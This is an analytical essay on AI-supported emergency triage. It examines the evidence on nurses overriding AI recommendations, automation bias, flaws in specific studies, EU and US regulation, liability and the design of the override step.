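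A department usually catches more critical patients by putting more people in the top levels. Here the number of people at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, so catching more critical patients did not lengthen the priority queue. The number at level 3, the crowded middle level, also fell. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) describes level 3 patients' waits as extended, so having fewer patients there is a practical gain if the new levels are right.

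The patients probably differed between the two periods, which weakens this evidence of better sorting. The first department adopted the tool on 19 May 2021 and the last on 4 April 2023, so at both, the 180 days before adoption ran through a winter and the 180 days after ran through a summer. The first department's winter was 2020–21, when COVID-19 was filling hospitals and many people with minor problems stayed away. Their return would have increased visits at levels 4 and 5 whatever the software did. If all 7,840 additional visits were for minor problems, they would account for nearly two-thirds of the growth at those levels.

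Levin and colleagues argue instead that shorter stays made room for 9.6% more patients, and the hospitals' revenue rose by $15.4 million. Median time in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other factors they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. But stays that are 5% shorter free up room for about 5% more patients, so shorter stays could explain only about half of the increase in patients.

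The mix of patients at each level changed too. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), older patients moved towards the high levels and younger ones towards the low levels. The deaths among older "green" patients in Stockholm are a reason to favour that shift. Shortness of breath became more common among high-acuity patients, and chest pain among low-acuity ones. Many people with chest pain can safely wait, but the averages can't show whether nurses moved the right ones down. Taylor and colleagues also leave open whether better triage led to better outcomes after patients left the department.

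The tool's manufacturer funded the study. The economic analysis has eight authors, and three of them, including the lead author, list Danaher Diagnostics, part of the group that sells the tool, as an employer. A fourth works for another Danaher company. These ties aren't a reason to dismiss the results, but an independent team should repeat the before-and-after comparison because this design leaves researchers many choices about what to adjust for.

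### Why nurses who agreed more also did better

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the software. Nurses in the high-agreement group generally outperformed the AI alone, while those in the low-agreement group always did worse than the AI.

A nurse who accepts every AI recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI on her patients, so if a group of nurses is more accurate than the AI on the same patients, the whole difference must come from their overrides. This would suggest that the high-agreement nurses made few overrides, most of them correct, while the low-agreement nurses overrode the AI often and lowered accuracy overall. The argument fails if the figure for the AI alone covers all the nurses' patients, because the high-agreement nurses may then just have had easier cases.

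Even on the same patients, a net result doesn't show how many overrides helped and how many did harm. Suppose two nurses each see 100 critically ill patients, and the model puts 80 of each nurse's patients at level 1 or 2. The first nurse moves up 6 of the 20 the model missed and moves down 2 of the 80 it caught, so 84 end up at level 1 or 2. The second moves up 8 and moves down 14, so 74 do. The second nurse does worse than the model overall, but she corrects more of its misses than the first. If her manager told her to agree with the model more often, she might stop making the 8 good overrides along with the 14 bad ones.

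Differences in nurses' skill could produce the whole pattern even if no nurse ever saw the model's output. Suppose the model is right about 80% of patients on a simple urgent-or-not question, and nurses make their judgments independently of it. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will match the model on 74% of patients (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). A nurse who is right 60% of the time will match it on only 56%. Because the model is usually right, a nurse who is right more often also agrees with it more often. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have started with better clinical judgment and a better sense of when to follow the software.

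The patients each nurse sees may also affect her agreement with the model and her accuracy. A sprained ankle is easy for both the nurse and the model, so a nurse who mostly sees minor injuries will score high on both measures. Both will be lower for a nurse who sees many confused 85-year-olds arriving by ambulance. Shifts could have the same effect. At 3 a.m. in a full department, a nurse may have two minutes for a patient, record a vague complaint that misleads the model, and make a worse decision herself. If newer nurses work more of those nights, less skill, harder patients and busier shifts could all lower their agreement and accuracy.

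Researchers could separate some of these explanations by checking how the same nurses performed before the software arrived. If the high-agreement nurses were already better by the same margin, agreement is only a marker of skill. Comparing nurses who worked the same shifts at the same entrance would also help. The strongest test would be to randomly assign nurses to see the recommendation or not, which nobody did here.

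Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping human decision-making is "critical". Their results support this for nurses who outperformed the model. But patients seen by nurses with low agreement would, on average, have received more accurate triage levels if the software's recommendation had stood.

### Why nurses added nothing to the model at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger group of nurses, at Mount Sinai in New York. For each adult visit, 574 triage nurses answered yes or no to whether the patient would be admitted, and the study compared their answers with a model's predictions for the same 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The nurses did not see the predictions, and the model did not affect anyone's care.

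| | Nurses | Model, cut-off 30% | Model, cut-off 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% | 45.3% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 86.7% |

At the 30% cut-off, the model beat the nurses on every measure. When the researchers combined the nurses' answers with the model at the 50% cut-off, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly below the 86.7% for the model alone. Nover and colleagues take this to mean that the nurses' predictions added no value to the model's.

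The way they combined the two makes that conclusion doubtful. The model and the nurse each had one vote, and the combined system predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were in favour, so both had to predict it. A nurse could therefore override the model downward, by cancelling a predicted admission, but not upward, by adding one. At the 50% cut-off the model missed 4,986 of the 9,123 patients who were admitted, and under this rule the nurses could not correct any of those errors.

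The nurses' vetoes may still have contained information. Of the patients the model flagged at that cut-off, 77% were later admitted. Suppose that 63% of the flagged patients the nurses vetoed were admitted. The nurses would have picked out patients who were less likely to need a bed, but cancelling the prediction would still be wrong more often than right. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because predicting that no patient would be admitted would score 80.6%, only one percentage point less than the nurses.

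The model's inputs included the nurse's ESI level and the text of her triage notes, and the ESI level was one of its three strongest single predictors. The same nurse gave her yes-or-no answer a moment later, so the model already included much of what she knew. The comparison is therefore between a nurse's quick guess and a model that combines her assessment with the patient's history.

Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues that bears more directly on overrides. In that study, nurses did worse overall than a simple score at predicting admission, but did better when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai study couldn't test this because its nurses could only answer yes or no, not say how confident they were.

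Predicting admission also differs from judging urgency. The man with low blood sugar needed quick treatment but not admission, while the man with a grazed hand was admitted but could safely wait. In 1.8 million earlier visits, the same hospitals admitted only 38.6% of level 2 patients. They admitted about 157,500 level 3 patients, more than from levels 1 and 2 combined. A nurse who ranked the waiting room by chance of admission would put many of these level 3 patients ahead of patients who need treatment now.

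Admission was a sensible target for the Mount Sinai researchers because they wanted to plan beds. The tool that Taylor and colleagues studied uses the chance of admission only to separate the three less urgent levels, which limits the problem. A nurse using it still has a good reason to override it when a patient's need for a bed doesn't match how quickly they need care.

### Missed cases against extra escalations

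Ashour and El-Banna (2026) assessed how well AI triage performs in a meta-analysis published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in October. In four studies of critical illness or deterioration in adults, the pooled area under the curve was 0.874 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Four studies also compared a model with conventional triage, and the model's advantage ranged from 0.065 to 0.120.

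These figures come from real patients, but they measure how well a model ranks people, and to use the model a department also has to choose a cut-off. Ashour and El-Banna therefore projected, rather than observed, what might happen in 10,000 emergency visits. Under their assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the cut-off sits, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms.

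A department with 200 visits a day reaches 10,000 visits in 50 days. In this scenario, it would have one or two extra false alarms a day and catch one more critically ill patient every one to four days. Most departments would probably accept that. If the fewest extra false alarms go with the fewest extra patients caught, and the most with the most, there would be between three and four extra false alarms for each additional patient caught. That is close to the four that Dutch nurses added when they overrode software for chest discomfort. If the ranges don't match up this way, the ratio could be anywhere from about one to ten.

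The three American departments, by contrast, caught more critical patients without putting more people in the top levels, at least in the reported figures. The model's cut-offs or the change of season could explain this. Neither the pooled figures nor the scenario accounts for nurses rejecting some recommendations. If nurses dismissed half of the additional false alarms and none of the correct warnings, the ratio of additional false alarms to additional correct warnings would halve. If they dismissed the same share of both, there would be fewer of each but the ratio would stay the same.

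### The Istanbul trial

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports that AI triage greatly reduced deaths at a very busy public hospital in Istanbul. It compared Infermedica, a commercial program that asks about symptoms and proposes an urgency category, with the ESI and the Manchester system. The study included 6,000 adult patients per system over 23 days in late 2024. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system and 39% lower than with the ESI. Average waits were 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with Manchester.

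This may not have been a randomised trial. The abstract describes patients as randomised, but the discussion calls the design observational and says it can't establish cause. A computer selected the 18,000 patients from all eligible visits during the study period, then allocated them to the three systems. If that happened after the visits, no nurse could have used the assigned system when the patient arrived. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, and waived consent because the research analysed routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. Standard care at this hospital was a three-colour scale, which wasn't one of the systems compared.

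The three groups also differ in ways that random allocation should have prevented. Boğa sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, using the same definitions for every system. The poor-risk group made up 9.9% of Infermedica patients and 20.0% of Manchester patients. With 6,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of even two percentage points. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which would make the comparison of deaths unfair, or the triage system affected how staff recorded risk, which would mean the risk groups can't be used to correct that comparison.

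The study excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. It defines poor-risk patients as those with severely impaired vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate intervention, so it should have included almost none, but its three groups contain 2,404 of them.

The number of deaths is also hard to believe. The width of a confidence interval depends largely on the number of deaths, and the published interval (0.32 to 0.47) implies roughly 150 in the Infermedica group and 375 in the Manchester group. That would mean about 6% of the Manchester patients died before leaving the emergency department. In Stockholm, 5.8% of patients aged 60 to 79 in the most urgent category died over a full week. If the Istanbul result were a true effect of triage, the choice of system would account for more than 200 deaths in 23 days, in a group that was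 supposed to exclude unstable patients.

Smaller inconsistencies add to the doubt. The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, presumably a wording mistake. Two doctors reviewed 300 cases per system for triage errors, but the table gives 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. An error rate of 0.93% in 300 cases would be about three patients, far too few for the very small p-values beside it. In the satisfaction survey, all scores in the Infermedica group were at least 8 out of 10, and all scores in the Manchester group were at most 8. Until other researchers have examined the raw data, the mortality result shouldn't influence any decision about AI triage.

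We could learn little about disagreement from this trial even if it were flawless, because nurses had to follow each system's protocol strictly. Boğa recommends that hospitals give clinicians a way to override the AI, but the paper has no data on what happens when clinicians override it.

### Few studies follow individual overrides

Research from 2025 and 2026 contains almost nothing on what happened to individual patients after a nurse overrode an AI recommendation. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025), a systematic review, found mostly single-centre studies. It also found gaps in the evidence on patient outcomes and too little information on whether clinicians accepted the tools.

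Many studies instead score nurses and AI separately against a third party. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave 53% of children the same level as a physician did, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3, both now old models. These percentages don't show whether nurses should defer to ChatGPT or ignore Grok, because they don't show whether nurses and AI were right about the same children. The children nurses got right could include all of those ChatGPT got wrong, or none of them. Overriding ChatGPT could be very valuable in the first case but would be worthless in the second.

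Researchers have asked nurses about AI triage in daily use more often than they have followed the patients. By mid-2025, nine emergency departments in Shanghai were using the same AI system, which proposed one of four triage levels based on vital signs and the patient's complaint. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses there who had used the system for at least three months, but it measured their intention to use the system, not what happened when they disagreed with it. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* interviewed Chinese emergency nurses and found that they understood the value and risks of AI triage fairly well but were vague about their own responsibilities when using it. Nurses who don't know whether they are responsible for the level the software proposes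 may override it too rarely, or may override it to protect themselves.

More evidence may come from the project described in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a 2026 protocol that aims to improve triage accuracy with real-time evaluation and AI. But the data for a study of overrides probably exist already. The software in the three American departments asked nurses whether they agreed with its triage level and recorded the level they chose, so researchers could find every patient for whom the two levels differed and check which one better matched the outcome.

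## Whether the power to override makes AI triage safer

Because few studies have followed individual overrides of AI triage, the case for giving nurses the power to override rests largely on an argument with four premises: the nurse has information about the patient that the system lacks, she can tell when the system is wrong, she has the time and authority to act, and she doesn't make the same mistakes as the system. If all four hold, she should correct more errors than she adds.

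How many she adds matters as much as how many she corrects. Suppose a system gives the right level to 90 of 100 patients, and a nurse corrects half of its 10 errors. She improves 5 levels. If she also overrides 6% of the 90 correct levels, she spoils about 5, and the gain is gone. A better system makes the override harder to justify on these terms. If the system is right about 98 patients, correcting half of its errors improves one level, and wrongly overriding just 1% of the correct levels cancels that out. (This counts all errors as equal. Moving up one patient in septic shock could be worth several patients with sprained ankles waiting too long.)

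### What the nurse knows that the system doesn't

The easiest premise to defend is that a nurse can have information the model lacks. She can see how ill a patient looks, which the model in the three American departments could not take into account, and she can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. One Shanghai nurse interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* wanted the AI to ask more specific follow-up questions too, based on what the patient had already said.

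A hospital could reduce the nurse's advantage by giving the system more of what she knows. She could tick a box for "looks ill", or a language model could read her notes. But developers can only add inputs they have thought of. An override also lets the nurse act on problems they did not foresee, such as an oxygen probe that has slipped off or a record that belongs to someone else with the same name. Such cases are probably too rare to affect average accuracy, but they can cause very large errors, and an attentive nurse has a good chance of spotting them. This may be the best reason to keep an override even on a system that is more accurate than its users.

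The system can also have information that the nurse doesn't. If it gives the woman with belly pain a surprisingly urgent level, it may have made a mistake, or it may have used the record of her week in intensive care. The nurse can't tell which from the information she has, so she also needs to be able to recognise an error.

### How often clinicians notice a wrong recommendation

In the most relevant experiment on nurses, Ohio State engineering researchers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review 10 patient cases and rate their concern for each patient from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). The participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both the prediction and the notes.

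*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are changes in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases, not error rates. For example, if participants without AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the gap would be 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen it to 4.8, while a 110% decline would turn it into −0.3, meaning that participants were slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

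Participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results throughout, and the AI's notes sometimes pointed to data that contradicted its own prediction. Once a prediction appeared in a solid red bar, these notes had very little influence, and people followed the prediction even though the information needed to reject it was often on the screen.

Most participants were undergraduates, and they worked only from a screen. A triage nurse with a patient in front of her might do better. The percentages also come from the AI's best and worst cases, so they don't describe its average effect.

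Doctors can be misled too, even after training. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the group with the flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

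*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) compared each participant's readings of an X-ray examination before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was incorrect. Students gained about as much from correct feedback but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table compares the results with those of the other two experiments.

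| Participants | AI right | AI wrong | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing students and nurses (AI Frontiers) | 53–67% better, at the AI's best | 96–120% worse, at the AI's worst | Baseline |
| All radiography participants (*The impact of AI feedback*) | Accuracy up 13.4 points | Accuracy down 4.8 points | Baseline |
| Radiography students only | Accuracy up 13.0 points | Accuracy down 9.6 points | Baseline |
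| Inexperienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20.3% errors | 80.2% errors | – |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 18.7% errors | 75.2% errors | – |
| Very experienced radiologists | 17.7% errors | 54.5% errors | – |

Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of these errors could be due to those mammograms being harder to read, since the correct suggestions came with different images.

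A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals showed a similar pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold and that incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below the level without AI. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

Automation bias is a reason not to treat the override as the main protection from the software's errors. People are worst at judging a case when the advice is wrong, which is when the override is needed. This evidence is not a strong argument for removing the software, however. Based on the radiography figures, AI would improve average accuracy unless it was wrong about nearly three-quarters of the examinations.

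*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, provides some evidence from practice that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessment from the notes of those who hadn't. But the result could be the same whether doctors checked the assessment carefully or ignored it, and it doesn't show what they did when the assessment was wrong.

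### When clinicians reject correct advice

The mammogram experiment also shows how much accuracy readers can lose by overriding good advice. The suggestions in the last 40 cases were right 70% of the time. Weighting the published error rates by that split gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for moderately experienced readers and 71% for very experienced readers. The two less experienced groups would therefore have done better on average by accepting every suggestion, and the most experienced group gained only about one percentage point by being able to disagree.

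That small gain would disappear with a more accurate system. If the very experienced readers kept the same error rates, they would do worse than the system alone once it was wrong less than 28% of the time. Their error rates might change, though, because readers may come to trust a system that rarely fails. Many triage disagreements are also less clear-cut than this, because two levels can both be defensible.

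Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may never have received them, because the quality of the answers depends on what a doctor types in. Triage software that proposes a level automatically does not depend on what a doctor types in, but doctors can still reject its good answers.

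Nurses are most likely to dismiss good advice after a long run of bad advice. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a ward nurse who gets a third sepsis alert in one night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. The same could happen in triage if AI raises three or four extra false alarms for each additional critically ill patient it catches. A nurse who dismisses all of these alarms out of habit would also dismiss the one for the critically ill patient.

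The commentary's other example is a novice who sees a patient getting worse but delays reporting it because the system hasn't flagged anything. A department can have both problems, with nurses ignoring the system's warnings but feeling reassured when it gives none. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* adds that resistance to the technology and overreliance on it both make it harder to measure how well the tool works.

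### Whether nurses have the time and authority

A nurse who suspects an error still has to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. At triage the nurse can only look again, repeat a measurement or ask another question. The Shanghai interview study reports that the whole assessment takes 3 to 5 minutes. One nurse there said that windows kept popping up while entering a patient's details, and that five or six more patients were queuing by the end. Edmonton's duty nurses, who overrode their software far less than the study nurses did, may also have found its output hard to check.

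Ontario's eCTAS does not let nurses lower a triage level. The Shanghai nurses who had used AI triage said they could change its level when they disagreed, but had no clear rule on the limits of this authority. The researchers suggest that junior nurses may therefore follow the AI in complex cases, and that senior nurses hesitate for fear of disputes. This is plausible, but only 10 of the 18 nurses had used such a system, and the published quotations show general worry about responsibility without describing cases in which a nurse held back from overriding the AI.

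*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a larger survey in the same city, measured whether nurses felt safe to disagree with AI recommendations. It defines psychological safety as a nurse's belief that she can use, question, override or report concerns about these recommendations without blame or punishment. Between June and August 2025, 162 of the 196 eligible triage nurses (83%) in nine departments gave usable answers.

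Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety had attitude scores toward the system about 0.40 standard deviations higher, after accounting for how well the system suited their work and how clear its explanations were. Those two factors had associations of similar size with attitude (0.48 and 0.39). Nurses with better attitudes toward the system were much more likely to intend to keep using it. Worries about errors, legal ambiguity and accountability may have slightly weakened the link between attitude and intention, but the confidence interval included no effect.

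A survey like this can show which beliefs tend to go together among people who have used the system, but not whether nurses who feel safe override more often or choose the right patients when they do. One nurse may plan to keep using the software because she knows she can overrule it, and another because she trusts it completely and never checks. They would give the same answer about their intentions, even though only the first nurse offers any protection against a wrong triage level.

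The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a nurse who likes the system may have had fewer disagreements to feel unsafe about. And the survey may have measured nurses' temperaments more than their workplaces. If some departments blamed staff for overrides and others didn't, nurses in the same department should have given similar answers about safety, but the estimated share of the variation between hospitals was zero. That estimate is rough, with only nine hospitals, all early pilot sites, but it gives managers little reason to expect that a new policy would change the answers.

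To find out whether fear of blame suppresses overrides, researchers would need to link each nurse's survey answers to what she did when she disagreed with the AI. The survey's researchers call for studies that use system logs, override rates and triage outcomes.

### When the nurse makes the same mistakes as the system

A second check helps only if it catches patients the first one missed. Suppose a system misses 20 of 100 critically ill patients, and a nurse working alone would also miss 20. She would catch 16 of the system's 20 misses if their errors are unrelated, but none if they both miss the same patients.

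Nurses and models can share a bias from the start, for example against frequent visitors. The Ohio State experiment suggests that errors that were unrelated can also become related once nurses see the model's output. Working separately, the nurses and the algorithm had different strengths, and the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI found easy. When those cases came with a misleading prediction, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. In the example above, if seeing a low urgency level on the screen cut the nurse's chance of recognising a critical patient from 80% to 40%, both the nurse and the model would miss 12 patients instead of 4.

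So even if separate tests show that nurses and the software err on different patients, a hospital can't count on the full gain from combining them, because some of that gain may disappear once nurses see the software's proposed triage level.

The influence may last beyond the current case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a laboratory experiment in which people classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells, some with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice about one type of image. People with the AI misclassified 32% to 35% of those images, compared with 4% for people without it. In a second phase, the groups that had used the AI still misclassified 15% to 24% of the same type, compared with 6% for the others. This task differs greatly from triage, where nurses get years of other experience. Still, a nurse who learns triage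 while using the software could learn to make the same errors and then fail to notice when the software makes them.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act writes much of this argument into law. It lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, as quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

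Neither article sets a minimum time for the decision or requires proof that overseers catch errors. AI Frontiers also criticises Article 14 for calling for human oversight without addressing how AI changes human decisions. People can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it, as the doctors with 20 hours of AI training showed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 14 unchanged but softened the general duty on training. Organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

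A developer can't avoid these duties by adding a human check. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

The Act may not apply to the Dutch telephone triage software, which has the best evidence on overrides. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the Act's definition of an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and notes that not all automated decision-making meets this definition. The Dutch software probably doesn't, because it only applies triage rules written by people.

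The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which includes emergency triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products that need outside approval, or safety components of such products. Triage software that is also a medical device can fit both descriptions.

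It isn't settled which date applies to triage systems that meet the product test. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the draft as saying that these systems "will be classified as high-risk pursuant to that provision and Annex I". Annex I is the list of product laws, so this wording suggests August 2028. But Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the same draft as applying both routes at once, which would also bring in the December 2027 date. Under the Omnibus, developers follow the medical device approval procedure when both routes apply, but this doesn't settle the date. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, so a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027. That date applies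 in any case to software that only puts patients in order and isn't a medical device.

For medical devices, what the duty requires could also change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that industry groups lobbied for only device law to apply, but the final compromise kept both device law and the AI Act. However, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit duties under Articles 9 to 15, including the override requirement in Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit.

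Under the rule described in the European Commission draft, the duties apply to a system already on the market before the cut-off only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14, but its rules on which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates partly reflect a similar assumption about human judgment. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical device rules. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

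That is difficult for a nurse with three minutes and a model made of many decision trees. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when people lack time to consider other information, and it treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. The FDA replaced this guidance with a more lenient version in January 2026, but guidance can't remove the condition in the statute.

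A federal non-discrimination rule from 2024 covers patient care decision tools, whether or not they use AI. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The rule doesn't require an override. It also doesn't ban these characteristics as inputs, so a model could still use age to rate an 85-year-old as being in more danger than her pulse suggests.

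Some state laws may protect nurses who disagree with software, although legislators wrote them for other purposes. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that an instruction would breach her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor", which protects her from retaliation while a committee of peers reviews the matter. This could plausibly cover a manager's order to accept every triage level the software proposes, but the process is too slow for an ordinary disagreement about one patient at a busy desk.

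### Liability for overriding and for accepting

In most negligence cases, a court asks whether a reasonably careful nurse with the same information would have done the same thing. The triage level the software assigned is part of that information and can support her decision or count against it, but it doesn't settle the question. A nurse can be liable for accepting level 4 for a man who was visibly in shock, or for lowering a man with crushing chest pain from level 2 to level 4 without a good reason. She shouldn't be liable just because the software turned out to be right.

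However, a nurse who accepts a level that is too low can point to a record showing that the software had assigned the same level. If she lowers a level and the patient gets worse, the record shows that she rejected the software's warning. Raising a level is safer still for her, because the patients who then wait longer will rarely know why and are even less likely to sue. A nurse who worries about liability therefore has a reason to raise doubtful cases and leave high levels alone, even when this makes other patients worse off overall. This could partly explain why the overrides in Montreal and in the Dutch stroke calls were mostly upward, although clinical caution would produce the same pattern.

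A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs, and it can also be negligent itself, for example if it ignores repeated reports that the software underestimates how urgent older patients' cases are. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But a manufacturer that provides an override can argue that the nurse made the final decision. If the nurse has no realistic chance of using the override well, it could protect the manufacturer more than the patient.

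*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of how nurses can use AI safely, recommends that hospitals let nurses override AI and report concerns without fear for their careers, and that they not hold nurses solely accountable for a system's limitations. The Shanghai survey's researchers propose, more narrowly, that hospitals consider protecting nurses who follow institutional protocols in good faith when the AI's recommendation later proves inaccurate. If the protocol is to accept the AI's triage level, this rule would protect a nurse who accepts a wrong recommendation but not one who overrides a correct one for a sensible reason. Accepting would then be the safer choice for the nurse, whatever her own assessment of the patient.

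## How to design the override step

Liability can make it safer for a nurse to accept the software's triage level, and a badly designed screen can also make it quicker. If accepting takes one tap but overriding requires a menu, a typed reason and a colleague's approval, she will probably override less often, whatever her assessment of the patient. Researchers have tested few of these design choices in triage, so most advice has to come from other medical tasks or from the rules of existing triage systems.

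### Whether the nurse records a level first

In Ontario, the software calculates a triage level before the nurse enters one. Niagara Health's *Triage and ECTAS* tells nurses to leave the acuity field blank, choose a complaint and its modifiers, and click a button that calculates the level. Alternatively, the nurse could enter a provisional level, see the software's level, and then keep or change her own.

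The main argument for having clinicians decide before they see the AI's estimate is that seeing it shifts their judgment towards it. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the AI's estimate moved people's final judgments roughly halfway towards it, and further under time pressure, which triage nurses nearly always face. Deciding first doesn't remove this effect. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they still sometimes changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

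Whether doctors answered before or after seeing the AI's analysis made little overall difference to their scores in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which are closest to a triage decision, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the trial planted no errors in the AI's answers, so it provides little evidence about cases in which a nurse needs to override. The doctors also spent more than ten minutes on each case.

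A nurse who has committed to a triage level may also stick to it when she is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people switched only 34% of the time. They kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

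Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In a simulation that combined recorded judgments, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. However, the study's averages suggest that the tie-breaker added little judgment of their own. The first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. Tie-breakers were also right in about 21, the same number as if they had always accepted the AI's answer, while people who saw the AI's advice were right in about 17 or 18. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break method was 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which few triage desks could supply.

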